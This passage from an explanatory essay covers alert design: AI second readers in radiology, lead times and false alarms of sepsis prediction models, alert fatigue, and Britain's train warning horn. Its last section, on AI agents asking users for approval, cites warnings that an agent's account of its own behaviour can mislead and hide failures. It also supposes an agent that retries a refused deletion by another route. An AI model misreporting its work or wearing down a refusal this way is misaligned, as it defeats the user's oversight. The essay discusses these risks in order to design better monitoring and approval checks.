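| **Topff and colleagues, chest X-rays** | 25,104 | 5,289 (21%) | 35 missed findings (1 in 150) | Under 5 hours, plus a hospital review of 47 cases |
| **Sandbank and colleagues, breast biopsies** | 5,954 | At most 590 (10%) | Total not reported | Extra sections or stains after a quarter of alerts |
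| **Aslam and colleagues, stomach biopsies** | 848 | About 47 (6%) | 8 lesions (about 1 in 6) | Review by at least two pathologists, sometimes with extra stains |

The rates are not directly comparable, because a patch of metaplasia is much more common and usually less urgent than a cancer. All four studies also have authors who work for the company that made the software. In the Welsh study, the pathologists who settled disagreements knew what the software had found, which may have made them more inclined to agree with it.

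### Who should take the second look

In PRAIM, the alert went back to the radiologist who had just judged the examination normal. She already has the images open and can reconsider within a minute or so, but to change her judgement she has to admit a mistake. Sending the disagreement to someone else avoids this problem and spares the original reader many false alerts. It takes longer, though, which matters if the missed finding is urgent, such as a collapsed lung.

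A new reader can be anchored as well. If she learns that the software flagged cancer and her colleague reported "normal", she has two opinions in mind before she looks. Sanchez, Alford and colleagues (2023), in *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction*, propose asking her a neutral question, such as whether the patient has a collapsed lung, without revealing who thinks so. She would be asked such questions both when the software found the condition and when it did not, so the question would not give the answer away.

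Their proposal would send disagreements to another reader only when they involved urgent findings and the software's prediction seemed trustworthy. They tested it in a simulation based on 9,775 patients at a Vietnamese hospital, where the radiologist and the software disagreed on about 6.5% of judgements on average. The full design reduced the total simulated workload by 4.8%, even with second readings for 5% of urgent disagreements. But the time for each task was an estimate, and one radiologist had read more than 99% of the X-rays, so the result could be very different in other departments.

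The choice of second reader makes no difference when the first reader and the software miss the same problem. The Welsh study counted a diagnosis as correct whenever the pathologist and the software agreed, so its reported 100% sensitivity for cancer excludes any cancers that both missed. The radiologist using a second-look system likewise gets no warning of a problem that both she and the software miss. When she records "normal" and no alert follows, she may take the silence as confirmation from a second expert.

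To look for cancers that both the radiologist and the software missed, a department could have someone re-read a random sample of the examinations both classified as normal, but in screening the sample would have to be very large. Even at the control group's detection rate in PRAIM, 10,000 normal-tagged examinations would yield only two or three cancers. It is more practical to trace the women who develop cancer later, retrieve their earlier mammograms, and record how the radiologist and the software each classified them at the time.

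## Live monitoring: when to interrupt and how often

A hospital patient can get much worse before anyone responds to an alert, whereas a mammogram will look the same an hour later. Alerts in live monitoring therefore have to come early enough for someone to notice them, check what is happening and act, and that person is usually busy with something else.

*Lead time* is the time between an alert and the event it predicts. Suppose a nurse takes 10 minutes to notice an alert and 15 to examine the patient, a doctor arrives 30 minutes later, and antibiotics take another 45 minutes to order and give. The alert then needs a lead time of at least 100 minutes for treatment to start before the event.

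Designers can get more lead time by lowering the alert threshold, because a rising score will cross it sooner. But this also causes more false alarms, because the early signs of most emergencies appear in many people who never have one.

### Lead time in sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, whose software holds many American hospitals' patient records, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the model's second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. For each system, they chose the threshold at which the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases before the patient met the clinical criteria for sepsis.

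| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged visits that involved sepsis** | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| **Median lead time before the patient met the criteria** | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| **Median lead time before clinicians first acted** | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

The last row is measured back from the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, any of which suggests that a clinician already suspected sepsis. This makes it the better guide to whether clinicians learn anything new from an alert. In Oregon, at least a quarter of the correct alerts came practically no earlier than the first order.

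At Emory, a quarter of the correct alerts came 42 minutes or less before the patient met the criteria. A hospital that needed 100 minutes to respond would be too late for all of these, although each counts as a success in the model's sensitivity. Late alerts can still be useful because treatment helps even after the patient meets the criteria, but sensitivity alone doesn't show how many alerts came early enough.

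Wong and colleagues also excluded from the 60% figure patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour and had no blood count, because the model cannot make reliable predictions in that hour without one. In Michigan, these patients were 30% of all sepsis cases. If we count them as misses, the model flagged about 42% of cases there.

Alerts that make less specific predictions are more often right. Only 2% to 4% of the scores above the threshold came within four hours of sepsis, but 13% to 26% came before sepsis at some point in the same hospital stay. The possibility that a patient will develop sepsis during the stay is a good reason to put them on a watchlist, as Wong and colleagues suggest, but not to call a nurse away from another bed.

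The first version of the model did much worse. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* summarises a 2021 validation, also led by Wong, in which it detected 33% of sepsis cases, 12% of its alerts were correct, and its AUC was 0.63. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUCs at other hospitals ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. One weakness was that the first version used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so a doctor's decision to treat an infection could raise the score. The second version outperformed it at all four sites in 2026.

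TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* reports a study of 166,943 emergency visits in which Epic's separate model for children identified only 36% of 189 sepsis cases, and only 30% early. Because 99.9% of the visits did not involve sepsis, the model's 99% negative predictive value offers little reassurance. The article presents that value as reassuring, although the researchers warned of a "false sense of security".

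### False alarms and the work they interrupt

People comply less with a monitor that often gives false alarms, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. They may ignore its alerts or finish what they are doing before they respond. In Schuler's meta-analysis, people checked more when the positive predictive value was lower, and more often acted on alerts without checking when it was higher.

Ignoring alerts at random does not help, yet some people respond at a rate that matches the monitor's accuracy. If a nurse in Michigan answered a random 13% of sepsis alerts because 13% are real, she would reach only 13% of the flagged patients who had sepsis. She would do better to glance at every alert, provided that a glance is enough to rule some out.

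False alarms can also damage the rest of a person's work. Schuler describes a 2007 experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley in which participants did a tracking task while monitoring for system failures. One group had no automated aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were 60% reliable. In one of those two groups, the aid's errors were all false alarms, and in the other they were all misses.

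Misses reduced reliance, so people checked more when the aid was silent. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. People whose aid was prone to false alarms also did worse at tracking than people whose aid was prone to misses, and worse than people with no aid. This is probably because people are more likely to notice a false alarm than a miss. After many false alarms, someone may decide that the whole system is poor and start watching the raw readings herself, which protects her against its misses but takes time from her other work.

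Results from other experiments differ on which error does more harm. In 2006, Dixon and Wickens found that false alarms mainly hurt the monitoring task and misses mainly hurt the other task. Wickens and Colcombe then found that student pilots looking out for other aircraft did better with an aid that made four false alarms for every miss than with one that made equal numbers of each. Gérard and Manzey found that people reacted more strongly to misses. The answer probably depends partly on how quickly a person can check an alert and how demanding the other task is.

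In 2014, Manzey and others tested how people respond to alarms that are often false, using a simulated chemical plant where participants also had another task. Participants ignored many alarms when they had no way to check them, but far fewer when they could look up the underlying readings, even if looking took some effort. A heavier workload in the other task made them ignore alarms again. A monitor with many false alarms may therefore be tolerable if checking is quick, but a busy shift can undo the benefit.

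Schuler also cites Wickens and Dixon's synthesis of 20 studies, which found that automation did more harm than good when it was less than about 70% reliable. That threshold does not apply to rare problems. The Epic model was right about roughly 82% of the Michigan visits, but seven in eight of its alerts were false.

### How often people ignore alerts

*Alert fatigue* means that people respond less to alerts because they get so many, most of them unimportant. AHRQ's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a guide from the US government's healthcare quality agency, concludes that clinicians override the vast majority of warnings in prescribing software, including "critical" ones. It also describes how a hospitalised teenager received 38 times the correct dose of an antibiotic, largely because colleagues had told the doctor to ignore the alerts.

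Alert counts need careful interpretation. AHRQ cites a 2014 study in which the monitors on 66 intensive-care beds produced more than 2 million alerts in a month, which it reports as 187 per patient per day. But 2 million alerts in a month is about 1,000 per bed per day, so the lower figure presumably includes only some of them, such as those that made a sound. Neither figure measures how many alerts the nurses ignored.

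Response logs are more useful, and they are available for one sepsis system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which prompts clinicians to record whether they think an alerted patient has sepsis. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS produced 31,591 alerts in 469,419 hospital visits. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 53% of the alerts within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. Clinicians will evidently answer most alerts when there are few of them (about one for every 15 visits) and a fair share are real. However, a log entry does not prove that someone examined the patient carefully.

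There is less evidence from teleradiology, where radiologists read scans sent from distant hospitals. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who used software that marks possible bleeding in the head. Only 12 thought false alerts were infrequent enough to be acceptable. Thirty-three trusted the software when it agreed with them, but only two trusted it when it disagreed. If they behave as they say, the software will rarely change their minds.

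Only four of the 65 said they looked less carefully after a negative result. This is hard to reconcile with the losses in the mammogram experiments, but radiologists may not notice that they are doing it, or may not like to admit it. The survey measured opinions, and Del Gaizo and colleagues do not treat this answer as a record of behaviour.

Figures for security operations centres, where analysts watch an organisation's computer networks, are weaker still. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, quote a 2023 survey by Vectra AI in which teams said they could not deal with 67% of their 4,484 daily alerts. These figures should carry little weight because they are respondents' estimates and Vectra AI sells attack-detection software. Conklin and colleagues also cite research showing that analysts learn to ignore kinds of alert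 that ordinary local activity explains, a sensible habit that could lead them to miss an attack that looks like ordinary activity.

Some hospital studies have found slower responses to real events when false alarms were frequent. Part of that delay may come from workload, since a nurse with many alarms often has sicker patients and more to do.

### Whether sepsis alerts save lives

TREWS has the better-known evidence on deaths. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that a 2022 study by Adams and others followed 590,736 patients in five hospitals, of whom 6,877 had sepsis and triggered an alert before receiving antibiotics. Those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were less likely to die in hospital than the others. Healthcare Dive quotes the company's summary that they were 18% less likely to die.

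All of these patients had an alert, so the study compared quick responses with slow or absent ones. It did not compare hospitals with and without TREWS. Clinicians may also respond faster to patients who would have done better anyway. In this invented example, confirming an alert quickly has no effect at all on survival:

| | Confirmed within three hours | Confirmed later or never |
|---|---|---|
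| **1,000 patients with typical symptoms, 10% die** | 800 patients, 80 deaths | 200 patients, 20 deaths |
| **1,000 patients with puzzling symptoms, 20% die** | 400 patients, 80 deaths | 600 patients, 120 deaths |
| **All patients** | 160 deaths in 1,200 (13.3%) | 140 deaths in 800 (17.5%) |

The death rate is 24% lower in the first column only because doctors recognised typical cases sooner. This is *confounding*, because the symptoms influence both the speed of the response and the outcome. Confounding can also have the opposite effect: staff may hurry to the sickest patients, which would make a quick response look less useful than it is.

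Adams and others adjusted for how ill the patients were, but they could adjust only for what was in the records. Records contain blood pressure and laboratory results, but are less likely to show that the symptoms puzzled the doctor or that the ward was two nurses short that night. A ward that answers alerts quickly probably also gives fluids quickly and notices when treatment isn't working.

The US Food and Drug Administration cleared TREWS for sale in 2026. According to Medical Device Network, the clearance was based on the same study, so it adds no new evidence about deaths.

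Randomised trials of other sepsis alerts avoid most of the confounding. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes one with 598 emergency patients, in which an alert in the patient's record and a message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Over the following month, patients with alerts spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for those without. In a Thai trial, 68.4% of patients with alerts received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% without, though the median time fell by only four minutes.

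Results on whether sepsis alerts reduce deaths are mixed. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a 2026 review, includes a trial by Shimabukuro and others in which fewer patients died with sepsis monitoring, and one by Scott and others that found no material effect on the sepsis outcomes it measured. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts.

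Comparing death rates before and after a hospital installs alerts can mislead, because survival may already have been improving. *Digital innovation in healthcare*, a study of British hospital groups, found that deaths were lower in every group after the introduction of sepsis screening. After adjustment for existing trends, the reduction was significant in only two of the three groups that had introduced it. The evidence that alerts speed up antibiotics is fairly good, but the size of any effect on deaths is uncertain.

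Clinicians confirmed 38% of evaluated TREWS alerts, but that figure is not a fair basis for ranking TREWS above Epic's model. The 13% to 26% for Epic's model comes from criteria applied to the records, at a different sensitivity and in different hospitals. The designs also differ. After feedback from clinicians, TREWS's developers made it wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting, which gives up some lead time for stronger evidence.

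Both figures may also overstate how well the software performs. A doctor who sees an alert may order cultures and antibiotics she would not otherwise have ordered, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis Wong and colleagues used.

### Interrupting, repeating, escalating and withdrawing

An alert should interrupt someone only if waiting for a natural break would do more harm than the interruption. A nurse measuring out a drug can finish before she looks at a sepsis alert that has a one-in-five chance of being right, but an alert that a patient's heart has stopped should interrupt her. AHRQ likewise recommends that only severe alerts interrupt, and points to aircraft cockpits, where designers keep minor alerts to a minimum.

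Conklin and colleagues propose adjusting interruptions to how busy the person is. Their example is a submarine technician who watches for cyberattacks alongside his other duties. The software would hold back minor alerts while the crew is avoiding a torpedo, but alert more readily when an open communications link makes an attack more likely. They have not tested the idea, and they acknowledge that it could encourage people to approve whatever the software decides. An attacker might also trigger a flood of alerts to keep a real warning off the technician's screen, if the software treated the flood as a sign that he was busy.

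A monitor that keeps recalculating can repeat the same alert many times. The Epic model scores a patient 32 times in eight hours, so a patient who stays above the threshold for that long could trigger 32 alerts. Wong and colleagues simulated silencing further alerts for eight hours after the first, which greatly reduced the number of alerts but did not make them more accurate. A silent period needs an exception for a patient who gets clearly worse, and the second alert should show what has changed ("Blood pressure has fallen since the 14:00 alert").

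If nobody answers, the alert has to go to someone else. Based on response times for TREWS, passing on every alert that nobody has evaluated within one hour would send 47% of alerts, almost 15,000, to a second person. Waiting three hours would cut that to 27%, or about 8,500, but some patients need treatment sooner. A hospital could use a short delay for its strongest alerts and a longer one for the rest. The second person also needs to see whether anyone has already opened the alert, or two people may each assume that the other is dealing with it.

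Alerts should expire too. Some on the submarine's display concern faults that the crew can't repair at sea, and others never clear. These belong on a maintenance list, because if they stay on the display, the technician learns to ignore it. When a condition ends by itself, the software should withdraw the alert but keep a record, since a patient whose blood pressure fell twice overnight may need attention even if it is normal now.

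Practices should decide in advance who reads software results that arrive after the radiologist has dictated the report. Several radiologists in the teleradiology survey complained of such delays, and one feared that the late output could "frame" him or her. A late result is a second-look alert, and discarding it would protect the radiologist from blame but leave a patient with a missed bleed untreated.

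### The horn that train drivers cancel

Britain's Automatic Warning System shows what can happen when people have to acknowledge very frequent alerts. Equipment on the track, usually about 180 metres before a signal, triggers a bell (or a similar electronic tone) in the driver's cab if the signal is green, or a horn if it is yellow, double yellow or red. If the driver does not press a button to cancel the horn within two or three seconds, the train brakes automatically. After he presses it, a black-and-yellow disc reminds him that he has cancelled a warning, but he has to control the train himself.

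The bell is an all-clear and the horn is an alert, and both are usually correct. But the horn sounds the same whether the driver must stop or only prepare to slow down. On a busy commuter line, a driver following another train may meet yellow signals for miles and cancel the horn at each, until pressing the button becomes part of driving. Pressing it proves that he is conscious and heard something, but not that he has read the signal.

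On 5 October 1999, a train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in London and hit an express, killing 31 people. The driver had pressed a button to cancel the warning horn for that signal. He died in the crash, so nobody can know whether he did it by reflex. The signal was hard to see and the sun was low, so he may have believed it showed a clear route. If so, the horn was a sign that he was wrong, but he had heard the same horn at many signals that allowed him to continue.

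A different horn for red would have given drivers more information. British railways instead added a second system at many signals, which brakes the train if it passes a red or approaches one too fast, even if the driver has cancelled the horn. Automatic braking is possible here because a machine can reliably detect that a train has passed a red signal, but a person still has to check when recognising the danger requires judgement.

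### Approval requests from AI agents

An AI agent is software that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running programs or sending messages, with little direction. Many agents ask their user for permission as they go. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The user is supposed to check the agent's actions but also wants the task done, and pressing "Approve" keeps the work moving, much as a driver pressing the button in the cab keeps a train moving.

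The alternative is to let most actions go ahead and interrupt the user only for questionable ones. In a hypothetical example, an agent takes 300 actions in an afternoon, three of them harmful, and a monitor flags 12, including two of the harmful ones.

| | Approve every action | Review flagged actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Requests** | 300 | 12 |
| **Time for each** | 10 seconds | 2.5 minutes |
| **Total time** | 50 minutes | 30 minutes |
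| **Harmful actions the user is asked about** | 3 | 2 |

If the monitor flags two-thirds of harmful actions and the user recognises 90% of those, she will stop 60% of all harmful actions on average. Asking her to approve every action is safer only if she can catch more than 60% of the harmful ones while reviewing 300 actions in a row at ten seconds each. The cry-wolf experiments and the railway horn make that seem unlikely, but they involved other tasks. Mitchell and colleagues argue from existing research and did not run an experiment that would settle the question.

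With flagging, the third harmful action goes ahead without anyone checking it. Conklin and colleagues would therefore make people review some of the actions their software handles by itself. Checking 14 of the 288 unflagged actions gives only a 5% chance of including the harmful one, but over many tasks these checks would give some idea of how often the monitor misses and keep the user in practice. It is safer to ask the user before every deletion, payment, publication or change to access rights, because a later review can't undo them.

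The request should also include evidence from the log of what the agent did and the exact command it is about to run. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent's account of its own behaviour can mislead and can conceal failures. They cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Conklin and colleagues suggest highlighting the single riskiest step when the person is busy, and they cite a study of security analysts that recommends showing evidence instead of a recommendation.

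For example, a request might read: "The agent is about to delete 1,204 files from the shared invoices folder. Your instruction was to clear temporary files. The last backup was on Monday." The file list and the preceding steps should be one click away. Buttons labelled "Delete 1,204 files" and "Keep the files" make a reflexive click less likely than "Approve" and "Deny", because the user has to read them to know which to press.

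If she does not answer, the deletion should stay blocked while the agent continues with parts of the task that do not depend on it. Otherwise she comes back from lunch to a stalled job and has a strong reason to approve the deletion just to restart it. Her permission should cover only the files on the list she saw, so the agent has to ask again if the list changes. If she refuses and the agent later tries to delete the same files by another route, the new request should show her earlier refusal. Without it, the agent could get permission just by asking until she is tired.
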